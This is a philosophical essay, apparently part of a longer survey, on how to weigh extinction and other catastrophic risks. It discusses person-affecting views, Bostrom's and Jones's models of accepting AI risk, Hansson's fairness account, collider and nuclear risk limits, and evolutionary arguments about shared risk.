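Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, disputes the reason for imposing such caution on everyone. Buchak holds that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should be as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. Mogensen asks what this means for a group. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. The total would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed, so someone who applies caution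 to the total would see no risk and toss the coin. But Afryea and Beom-seok each face a gamble, and if each squares the chance of getting 11, each values the gamble at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75, well below the 5 they already have.

Respecting people's attitudes to risk seems to require evaluating the gamble from each person's point of view, whereas Pettigrew's argument applies caution to total welfare. Mogensen knows of no person-by-person method that gives acceptable results when the choice also affects who will exist, as any choice about extinction does.

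This is a good reply to the argument from respect, but it doesn't answer someone who simply believes that terrible futures deserve extra weight. That person's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that preventing extinction makes a long, miserable future more likely. A fund that worked against permanent tyranny might lower both risks, and a cautious person would then favor it.

### The deaths of people now alive

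On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who are never born lose nothing, so extinction is bad mainly because it kills the living. A war that kills 99% of people is then 99 times as bad as killing the remaining 1%, which reverses Parfit's verdict that the second loss is worse. On this view, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth only as much as saving 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive.

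Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar position from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. Extinction would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause suffering and death, and traumatize people. Finneron-Burns argues that only the last two can make it wrong, because only they give someone grounds to complain.

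Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that this kind of contractualism allows its supporters to give weight to merely possible people. Anyone who wants to leave those people out therefore needs a further argument.

A view that counts only the interests of the living can still favor taking enormous risks with their lives. The dying man of ninety had little to lose from a dangerous cure and a great deal to gain. If the cure worked for everybody, much the same would be true of everyone now alive, since nearly all of them will otherwise be dead within a century.

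Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to artificial intelligence far more capable than people. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

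That compares launching now with never launching. People could also wait while safety research lowers the risk, at the cost of the deaths that happen in the meantime. In Bostrom's model the best delay is

t = (1/k) × ln[p(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, k is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the logarithm is negative, people should launch at once. Suppose research reduces the risk by 10% a year. They should then launch immediately if the initial risk is 5%, wait about eight months if it is 20%, and wait about nine years if it is 50%. In the cases where waiting pays, they launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because beyond that point ordinary deaths cost more years than the extra safety saves.

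The wait usually gets longer when Bostrom gives less weight to distant years, and shorter when he assumes life will be much better after the launch. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, while researchers can study the real system. He adds that the models alone don't support any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

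The acceptable risk depends heavily on the 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of annihilation in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that the paper omits future generations and consent. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, someone who appears to be Bostrom declines to defend the person-affecting view as correct.

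His two papers recommend such different things mainly because they count different people. If the calculation includes 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk by one percentage point saves an expected 10¹⁴ lives. A delay that harmed only the 8 billion people alive today could not outweigh that, even if all of them died.

Economic growth could also tempt people to take the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth. But as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and life more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

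How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, they should go on for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all, because that risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption.

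Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting for different benefits. In this model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling not far above its present level, so even infinite consumption justifies accepting only a small risk. Longer life justifies accepting much more risk, because it is the same kind of good that would be lost in extinction.

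Jones does count people born later, but discounts their welfare. As the discount rate approaches zero, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone also falls to zero, because an endless future is at stake. If the benefits include longer lives, less discounting instead raises the acceptable risk above 90%, partly because fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently. Even if births are fixed, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a planner who adds up welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%. These results assume the choice must be made now or never, and Jones agrees that it may be better to wait if the risk can be lowered first.

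### The value of humanity itself

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. The proper way to respond to something with final value is to cherish and protect it, which need not involve making more of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza wants it to last but doesn't want a second one. Frick can therefore say that humanity ought to continue without saying that the world needs as many happy people as possible.

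Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, sees a difficulty here, because people, unlike the Sphinx, die. Humanity can continue only if new people are born, so it is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. It seems Frick can accept this. He would want enough births to keep humanity going, though it is hard to say how many, and would have no reason to want more.

Like Jonas, Frick thinks the existence of humanity matters in itself, but he wants it to survive "in a flourishing state". If only misery lay ahead, this value would give little or no reason to prolong humanity's existence. Frick doesn't say how much that existence is worth relative to individual lives. If it were worth as much as the lives of the 8 billion people now alive, counting it would double the value of cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million, from 8,000 lives to 16,000. Someone who thought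 it was worth a thousand times as much would get about 8 million, and it isn't clear how to settle which value is right.

Humanity will end eventually whatever anyone does, which also raises the question of whether it matters when. In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), the philosopher James Lenman doubted that it matters, from an impersonal point of view, whether the end comes sooner or later. He thought that history has no natural shape that an early end would spoil, and that if it doesn't matter how many people there are, it is hard to see why it should matter how long there are people. But he thought each generation could still have its own reasons to want a later end.

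Adding up welfare doesn't clearly favor a later end either. If only the number of happy lives matters, trillions of people living at once are as good as the same number spread over a million years. *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction (2015)* argues that if extinction is bad only because of the welfare it prevents, enough extra welfare beforehand could make up for it. But the Earth can't hold trillions of people at once, so a longer future is probably the only way to have that many. Frick answers Lenman more directly, arguing that people who cherish something usually want it to last.

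If the value of humanity lies in what people can do, other beings might have it too. Frick's list includes language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to make art and do science. Minds copied from human brains into computers could have all of these, and perhaps conscious artificial intelligence could too. Ord says "humanity" in his definition should include any new moral agents that humans give rise to. Derek Shiller goes further and argues that if artificial beings would have much better lives than humans, people should bring about human extinction to free up resources for those beings.

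Finneron-Burns disagrees. On her definition, humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, so intelligent life without humans would be no better than extinction. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Who writes the symphonies may not matter from the point of view of the universe, but it matters to people because they feel kinship with their own kind.

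This gives humans a reason to care about human survival that an impartial observer need not share. Mogensen suggests that the right definition of humanity depends on why one values its survival. Someone who wants to conserve what exists will want successors who resemble us. Someone who cares about the values that will govern the future may accept very strange successors, as long as they became strange for good reasons. On the well-being account, successors count if their lives are good, which requires at least that they can have welfare. But if machines replaced humanity by killing everyone, their happiness would not benefit the people they killed.

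### Projects that need successors

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people depend on future generations more than they realize. He asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In another case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but humanity ends with the people now alive. Scheffler thought many people would become discouraged in either case. A researcher might see little point in looking for a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to find, and even reading or music might seem less worthwhile.

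The infertility case is useful because no one in it dies early. On a person-affecting view that counts only lost years, there is little wrong with it, yet most people would probably think it terrible for those living through it. Scheffler explains why without appealing to the welfare of people who are never born.

His account gives less reason to want humanity to last for a very long time. People already know that humanity will end someday, and they go on planting trees and looking for cures. They seem to need successors for some generations, perhaps some centuries, but hardly for a billion years. A sudden catastrophe would also leave nobody to lose heart, though one could still say the researcher's work had been in vain. And if the old man has no projects that outlast him, the account gives him no reason to refuse his cure.

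The possible loss to the living also has a limit. On Bostrom's figures, the average person now alive has about 40 years left out of a life of about 73. Even if extinction made everything living people had done worthless, their loss would be less than twice the loss from their deaths alone. Cutting the risk by one in a million would then be worth fewer than 16,000 lives. That figure would be higher if the unfinished projects of people already dead also counted.

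### Ranking the four risks

Anyone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives will rank the extinction risk far ahead of the others. Removing a one in 40 million chance of extinction saves about 250 million future lives in expectation, as well as 200 present ones. A government should then remove that risk even if it could instead save 200 million people from certain death. If every later century carries a 20% risk of extinction, removing the present risk saves only 300 lives in expectation, and preventing 301 certain deaths would take priority. If the future is likely to be bad enough, the government has a reason not to remove the extinction risk. The other three risks matter about equally, except that a disaster that killed 200 million people might also make later lives worse or fewer.

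If only the deaths of the living count, all four risks tie at 200. Finneron-Burns also counts psychological trauma, which could break the tie by putting the extinction risk last. A sudden extinction would leave nobody to grieve, while billions of survivors would grieve after 200 million deaths.

The extinction risk comes first on Frick's account because it is the only one that threatens humanity itself. How far ahead it comes depends on the value of humanity, which would have to equal about 8 billion lives to double the expected loss of 200 lives. The extinction risk also comes first on Scheffler's account, but the limit on what living people can lose keeps the expected loss below the equivalent of 400 lives. On his account, a government that could instead save 400 people from certain death should therefore save them.

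## The view that risk is a question of what people may impose on one another

A government that weighs 200 present lives against 250 million future ones compares totals without asking who is in danger, who gains from the technology that causes the danger, or whether the people in danger agreed to it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues that these questions belong at the center of any moral judgment about risk. He points out that people take risks, run them and impose them on one another, and that it matters whether someone who hopes to make a fortune risks their own life or somebody else's.

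On this view, the dying man of ninety may gamble with what is left of his own life. But his cure would endanger everyone else for his benefit, and that wrongs them whether or not he cares about them.

### What a total leaves out

Suppose gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory, and only one repairman is available. If he goes in, he can stop the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The manager could instead release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths if the repairman goes in and 10 if the manager releases the gas, so a manager who minimizes expected deaths would send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending the repairman in would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

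Ten expected deaths is a lot to accept to spare one man, and most people would probably want him to go if he volunteered. But this supports the view that risk is a question of what people may impose on one another, because the totals are the same whether he volunteers or his manager orders him in. The totals are also the same whoever gets the benefits. A polluting factory may do a country more good than harm overall even if its neighbors bear all the health risk and get little of the money.

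People often defend totals by appealing to the long run. If a region expects 400 road deaths a year, or 300 if seat belts are compulsory, making them compulsory will almost certainly save about 100 people a year. But Hansson also imagines a single choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of 50 deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of one death. The first has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.05 against 0.1, but nobody can know that choosing it will lead to fewer deaths. A regulator can get around this by applying one rule to a large group of decisions, so that good and bad luck cancel out. Nothing could cancel out a nuclear war, however, so the appeal to the long run is weakest for the largest catastrophes. Stefánsson mentions another common defense of expected utility, which derives it from principles about rational preference. That defense does not depend on repetition, so totals may still be defensible.

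### A right that would forbid almost everything

If people have a right not to be killed, they presumably have some right not to be put at risk of death. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a risk could be and still violate that right. If every risk of death does, nobody may drive through a town. Nozick thought that ignoring risks below some cut-off would fit badly with a tradition in which stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. That tradition sets no minimum size for harms, so it offers no obvious way to choose a minimum probability.

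Requiring everyone's consent doesn't help either. Each person could veto other people's cars, and they could veto that person's coal fire because its smoke endangers their health. Hansson calls the result a "society of stalemates". We could instead ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, but if some are more cautious than others, they might not agree on anything.

His own solution starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and he then tries to say what can override that right. A total benefit greater than the total risk is not enough, since that would let a factory's customers benefit while its neighbors bore the risk. Requiring that each risk benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's driving. But if everyone is allowed to drive, each person accepts a little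 danger from the others and can impose a similar danger on them, and all of them may be better off.

The exchange can also involve different risks. Two towns might each live with the emissions from making a product that the other uses. A system of such exchanges could still be unjust if one class did all the dangerous work and was barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore proposes that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Even then, the right not to be exposed to risk is only overridden, not cancelled, so there may be further duties to the people at risk.

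This is an attractive account of why people may drive, and it explains why the same risk can be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. It is less helpful for assessing a single new danger, because it applies to whole systems. Almost everyone is far better off in a modern society than outside one, so a company could add a small, pointless risk and the system would still work to everyone's advantage. The requirement that the system be "equitable" would have to rule this out, and Hansson, who calls the proposal preliminary, does not say exactly how.

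### When the danger is extinction

Suppose a technology will add 20 years to everyone's life if it works and will kill everyone at once if it doesn't. Someone with R years left can expect to gain if the risk is below 20/(R + 20). That threshold is 83% for a person with four years left and 22% for a child with 70. If people have 40 years left on average, adding up everyone's years would permit a risk of up to 33%, but at that risk the child would expect to lose years. A rule that requires an advantage for each person would permit at most 22%, and would permit no risk at all if some people got no share of the benefits from this technology or from anything else in the system.

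So fairness can make a society more cautious, but not necessarily very cautious. Few people would be happy with a 22% chance of extinction, even if everyone shared the gains equally.

The idea of a fair exchange of risks is harder to apply to future people. Drivers can exchange risks because they live at the same time, whereas people alive in 2300 cannot endanger people alive now. The idea may still apply when later people will certainly exist. If people bury nuclear waste this century, they will endanger those who later live above it, and we can ask whether the knowledge and wealth those later people inherit are a fair return for the danger.

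Extinction is different because no future person bears the risk and gets nothing for it. If the gamble fails, no future people exist to have lost anything, and if it succeeds, the people who come later will inherit the benefits. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, runs into the same problem when he asks who bears the loss of future lives. He answers that the people who will never exist bear it, as do those of us who lose our successors, but he concedes that each answer raises difficulties.

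A society could appoint someone to speak for future people. This representative could object to a technology that might leave those people poor or oppressed. But to object to extinction, the representative would first have to decide whether never existing is a loss, and fairness between people can't settle that. Taken alone, then, this view gives stronger reasons against leaving later generations a ruined world than against leaving no later generations. Tiarsmith found the same gap in theories of justice between generations.

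### When fairness and caution conflict

Among existing people, avoiding catastrophe can be unfair. Stefánsson shows this with Ann and Bob, the two doctors in the remote village. The table lists four arrangements, each with one expected death.

| Arrangement | What happens | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | A coin decides which doctor dies | 50% | 50% | 0 |
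| Shared fate | Both die or neither does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ann alone | Ann dies for certain | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Separate risks | Each doctor has an independent 50% risk | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Someone who wants Ann and Bob to end up equally well off has a reason to prefer the shared fate to the coin toss, but only the shared fate could leave the village with no doctor. Someone who wants them to have equal chances has a reason to prefer separate risks to letting Ann die, but separate risks could also lead to losing both.

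The conflict between equal chances and caution arises here because the risks are independent. If Ann's risk is p and Bob's is 1 − p, the chance that both die is p(1 − p). This is zero when one doctor bears all the risk and reaches its maximum of 25% when they share it equally. Ralph Keeney proved a general version of this result in 1980, and Rheinberger and Treich note that his theorem assumes independence. The coin toss avoids the conflict because one doctor's death guarantees the other's survival. Real villages can sometimes do something similar in an epidemic by having the doctors take turns treating patients, so that they have equal chances but are not both in danger at once.

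Caution cannot be reconciled with equal outcomes in the same way. The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed judging each outcome by the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be just as good. Suppose that life counts as 1 and death as 0, and that a planner takes square roots to give extra weight to whoever is worse off. With the coin toss, exactly one doctor lives. The average of the square roots is ½, so the outcome is as good as both doctors having ½² = ¼. With the shared fate, both doctors have an equal chance of getting 1 or 0 together, which is worth ½ on average, so the planner prefers this arrangement even though it might kill both.

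Thomas Schelling likewise favors a shared fate when he advises the family with four aircraft to fly together, so that none of them is left to mourn the others. His advice is persuasive partly because nobody outside the family depends on its survival the way the village depends on its doctors.

Rheinberger and Treich observe that outcomes are most equal when either everybody dies or nobody does. If expected deaths were the same, a planner who cared only about equal outcomes would choose a small chance of extinction over the certain deaths of a few. The reasons for separating the doctors don't apply to humanity as a whole, because extinction would leave no mourners and no village in need of a doctor. Someone who finds the planner's choice appalling must be relying on something other than fairness, such as the value of the future.

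### Where acceptable numbers come from

Regulators often need a numerical limit on risk before philosophers have agreed on what makes a system of risks fair. One of the earliest limits for a global catastrophe came from Arthur Compton, an American physicist who helped lead the wartime atomic bomb project. Before the first test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction that burned up the atmosphere or the oceans. In a 1959 magazine interview, Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of this had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower.

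Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found nothing that could have produced such a figure. The Los Alamos analysis gave physical reasons why the reaction could not spread, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested to Kent through an intermediary that Compton made the number up "off the top of his head". Bethe thought it far too large. But Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so he probably did regard a risk of that size as barely acceptable. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Accepting it meant judging that the bomb was worth this much danger to everyone on Earth, including people in neutral countries whom nobody had asked.

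The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York raised a similar question in 1999. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary matter and grow until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. Busza and colleagues pointed to the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years, and Dar and colleagues pointed to how rarely stars explode.

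These arguments put upper limits on the probability of disaster over the collider's planned ten years. The limits ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. Dar and colleagues' main limit was 1 in 50 million, which they called "safe and stringent". They added that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but a risk at their limit would add up over that time to about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

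Kent multiplied the limits by a world population of 6 billion, so a risk of 1 in 50 million means 120 expected deaths and a risk of 1 in 100,000 means 60,000. He doubted that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. The leader of a European panel on collider safety called this multiplication "absurd". Busza and colleagues had at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a "comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they withdrew such remarks and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

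The actual risk is zero if current physics is right, and none of these figures is an estimate of it. The test is still fair, because anyone who relies on the limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the real risk were that high. It assumes that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. Kent presents this as a standard principle of risk analysis, but a catastrophe-accepting person would reject it.

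He then derives a much stricter limit from British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk to the people most exposed below one in a million. A nuclear waste accident might kill about five people. Killing everyone would be roughly a billion times worse, so the equivalent limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting the 10¹⁷ people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

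This derivation changes the purpose of the British rule. A limit on the risk to the most exposed individuals protects each of them from bearing too much, however many others are in the same position. If everyone on Earth may face a yearly risk of one in a million, the rule allows a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies together, which would now mean 8,000 expected deaths a year. Getting to 10⁻¹⁵ requires a further judgment that total expected deaths matter as well as each person's risk.

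Some people involved in collider policy considered a looser standard based on asteroids. An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity, so the natural risk of extinction from such asteroids is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than this natural risk. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more die of natural causes.

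He seems right about this. A larger risk from asteroids is a good reason to spend money on asteroids first, but it doesn't give anyone permission to create another danger. The test assumes that people who already live with a bigger risk have no complaint about an added one, which ignores who added it and why.

Dutch regulators have limits of both kinds, for individuals and for totals. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter on engineering risk, a factory may not expose people in nearby homes to a yearly risk of death above one in a million. A second limit applies to accidents that kill many people at once. The yearly probability of an accident with n or more deaths should not exceed

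0.001 / n².

The rule limits the chance of ten deaths to 1 in 100,000, of a hundred to 1 in 10 million and of a thousand to 1 in a billion. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely, so the rule is catastrophe averse. It would have been neutral if regulators had divided by n instead of n². The stated reason for the square is that the public dislikes accidents with many victims. The authorities can still permit a plant that exceeds these limits if they justify the decision.

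Dutch engineers have also proposed a factor for consent and benefit. On their scale, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100 is tolerable for mountain climbers, who choose the danger and enjoy the climb. The figure is 1 in 10,000 for driving and 1 in a million for living near a factory, which people neither choose nor gain from. Hansson would approve of considering consent and benefit, but perhaps not of how the engineers set the figures. They took them from accident statistics, assuming that the risks people actually run show what society finds acceptable. He distinguishes the risks people accept from those that are acceptable, and inferring the second from the first requires a further premise.

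The square is no easier to justify, and Rheinberger and Treich complain that limits of this kind have little basis in theory. The Dutch government also didn't apply the idea everywhere. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that its limits for factories gave extra weight to large accidents, while cost-benefit studies of flood defenses gave every death the same weight. He thinks different limits can be reasonable where safety costs different amounts, but he also says that scientists have no superior knowledge of which risks everyone ought to accept.

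For advanced AI, governments have mostly specified how large a harm must be to count and let companies decide how probable it may be. A California law that took effect in January 2026 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose such a risk, but the law sets no limit on the probability of the harm. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

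OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defined "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It required safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently, but again gave no number. The lawmakers and companies judged how many deaths make a risk worth special attention, but the developers, who stand to gain most from going ahead, still largely decide how large a chance of those deaths is tolerable.

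### Who should choose the number

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that a small group with unusual values has had too much influence over what counts as an existential risk. They mainly criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism with the hope that people will become something better than human and the belief that the distant future matters most. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe, for example, includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". By that definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without much new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

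Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this strange. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp argue that relying on the approach alone is dangerous, because values affect which risks look worth taking. Someone who thinks humanity's purpose is to develop advanced technology will see a ban on dangerous research as a catastrophe in itself, while someone else may see it as the obvious precaution. They do not conclude that the approach is false.

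In "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp propose separating the study of what could kill people from the ethics of what would be lost. They would put policies to citizens' assemblies, since ordinary citizens will bear the risk. They also expect varied groups to make fewer mistakes than small groups of similar experts. They doubt that citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia.

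Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, so one could reply that studying it doesn't require unusual values. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this, and think people start to disagree when they consider other futures. But they could have gone further, because people who agree that extinction is terrible can still disagree about how much to give up to make it slightly less likely, and anyone who sets an acceptable level of risk has to take a position on that.

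A stronger reply is that a vote doesn't make a risk fair. A majority can approve a factory whose fumes reach only the minority, and the voters of one country can approve an experiment that endangers every other country. Future people have no vote, and the experts whom Cremer and Kemp criticize are among the few who speak up for them. The fact that these experts are a minority is not evidence that they are wrong.

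These are good reasons to let the experts argue their case, but not to let them decide for everyone else. It is less clear that citizens would choose stricter limits. Cremer and Kemp believe the public is often more cautious than governments, and cite surveys on nuclear weapons and climate change. Yet most of the surveys Rheinberger and Treich collected found no special aversion to catastrophes, so an assembly might well accept far more risk than Kent would.

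### How this view ranks the four risks

If the victims would come at random from the whole world, each person's chance of dying is 1 in 40 million in all four cases. The cases are therefore equal under a limit on individual risk, but not under the Dutch limit for large accidents. The last column of the table shows how many times over the Dutch limit each case is if the probabilities are yearly, although regulators wrote that limit for single factories, not for the whole world.

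| Risk | Each person's chance of dying | Times over the Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|
| Certain deaths | 1 in 40 million | 40 million |
| Even-odds risk | 1 in 40 million | 80 million |
| Mass-death risk | 1 in 40 million | 40 trillion |
| Extinction risk | 1 in 40 million | 1,600 trillion |

If we square the number of deaths, extinction ranks as by far the worst of the four risks, but this ranking reflects an aversion to large accidents rather than a concern for fairness. Someone who wanted equal outcomes would rank extinction as the least bad, since each of the other three risks would leave some people dead and others alive.

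Hansson's rule gives no ranking until someone says where the risks come from. Suppose the 200 certain deaths would all occur in a village next to a factory whose products the villagers never use, and everyone shares the benefits of the technology that might cause extinction. Each villager then faces certain death for other people's convenience, while everyone else faces a 1 in 40 million chance of death in return for something they want. The government should help the villagers first. If the 200 were instead mountain climbers who had freely chosen the danger, and the extinction risk came from a technology that enriched only its owners, the government should deal with the technology first.

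## Whether natural selection favours extra caution about shared risks

Schelling's example of a family of four showed that someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to fear a shared risk more than an independent risk with the same odds. Natural selection can still favor such a fear. Biologists and economists have worked out when it does, and their result is the most precise evolutionary argument for giving catastrophes extra weight.

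### One coin or many

In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, Okasha (2011) explains the argument with two types of animal. Safe foragers always leave 5 offspring. Risky foragers leave either 9 or 1, with equal probability, so they also average 5. Offspring inherit their parents' type, and the population is large.

Suppose each risky forager faces a separate coin flip, perhaps over whether it meets a predator. About half leave 9 offspring and half leave 1, so they average almost exactly 5, and neither type grows faster than the other.

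Now suppose that a single flip decides the outcome for all the risky foragers, as the weather might. They multiply by 9 in a good generation and by 1 in a bad one. Over one good and one bad generation, they multiply by 9 × 1 = 9, while the safe foragers multiply by 5 × 5 = 25. In the long run, the risky foragers grow as if each left √9 = 3 offspring, the geometric mean of 9 and 1. If the two types start out equal in number, then after ten generations, five of them good, there are about 165 safe foragers for every risky one.

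The expected number of risky foragers is still the same as the number of safe ones. But a few very lucky runs of coin flips account for most of that expectation, as they do for Taleb's gambler. In a typical run, the risky foragers' share of the population, which is what counts in selection, falls almost to zero.

Most real risks are partly shared. In the table, the risky foragers live in groups, each group shares one coin flip, and the offspring spread evenly among the groups each generation. An individual's chances are the same in every row.

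| Who shares a coin flip | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|
| Everyone | × 3 |
| Each half of the population | × 3.9 |
| Each tenth of the population | × 4.8 |
| No one | × 5 |

The economist Arthur Robson and the mathematical biologist John McNamara each published a general rule for such cases in the mid-1990s. Let s be a state of the environment, such as a harsh winter, let p(s) be its probability, and let r(s) be the average number of offspring that members of a type leave in that state. Selection favors the type with the highest value of

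Σ p(s) log r(s).

Luck that affects individuals separately cancels out within each state, so only the average r(s) matters there. Shared luck multiplies the whole lineage from one generation to the next, and the logarithm turns that multiplication into a sum that can be averaged over time. With separate flips, r(s) is always 5 and the formula gives log 5, whereas one flip for everybody gives ½ log 9 + ½ log 1 = log 3.

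Several authors have concluded that evolution gave people logarithmic utility. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that a population with any other preference will almost certainly become vanishingly small relative to one with logarithmic utility. Okasha points out that this holds only when all risk is shared. When all risk is independent, selection favors whatever maximizes the expected number of offspring. When the two kinds of risk are mixed, no utility function that depends only on an individual's own offspring will always produce the choices that selection favors.

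### A better gamble that loses

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that selection can even favor a gamble that is plainly worse for the individual. In Okasha's account of the example, one type takes a shared gamble on 9 offspring or 1, and the other takes independent gambles on 8.5 or 1, with each outcome having a probability of one half. An individual who wants offspring should choose the shared gamble, because it offers the same chances and a better prize. But the type that takes it grows by a factor of 3 per generation, while the type that takes the independent gambles grows by a factor of (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75.

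This looks irrational because it violates one of the least controversial principles of choice, which is to avoid an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of success and a better chance of reaching some. Expected utility theory implies this principle, so creatures that evolved to make such choices would violate it too.

The biologist Alan Grafen and the economist Philip Curry restored consistency by supposing that individuals care about how many offspring they have relative to the population average. If everyone else takes the shared gamble, someone who takes the independent one can expect 4.75 offspring whichever way the shared coin lands. That is about half the average in a good generation and 4.75 times the average in a bad one, so the expected ratio is 2.6. Someone who wants to do well relative to others should therefore switch to the independent gamble,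 and this choice is consistent with expected utility theory.

The advantage reverses when nearly everyone has switched away from the shared gamble. A lone individual who takes it then expects 5 offspring, while the others average 4.75. The two choices are equally good when about 7% of the population takes the shared gamble, and this mixed population also grows slightly faster in the long run than one in which everyone makes the same choice.

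Okasha doubts that evolution could easily produce creatures with such preferences, because an animal would have to keep track of everyone else's offspring as well as its own. Evolution may instead have produced creatures that want food, sex and offspring in absolute terms. They could still have inherited a cruder aversion to shared risks that makes some of their choices inconsistent.

### Spreading the risk

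Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, show that a population with a mixture of attitudes to shared risks usually does better than one in which everybody is cautious. Suppose that a safe option gives each individual one offspring, and a shared gamble gives everyone who takes it 4 or ¼, with equal probability. If everyone plays safe, the population stays the same size. The same is true in the long run if everyone gambles, because √(4 × ¼) = 1. If half of them gamble, the average number of offspring is 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, so in the long run the population grows by a factor of √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25 per generation.

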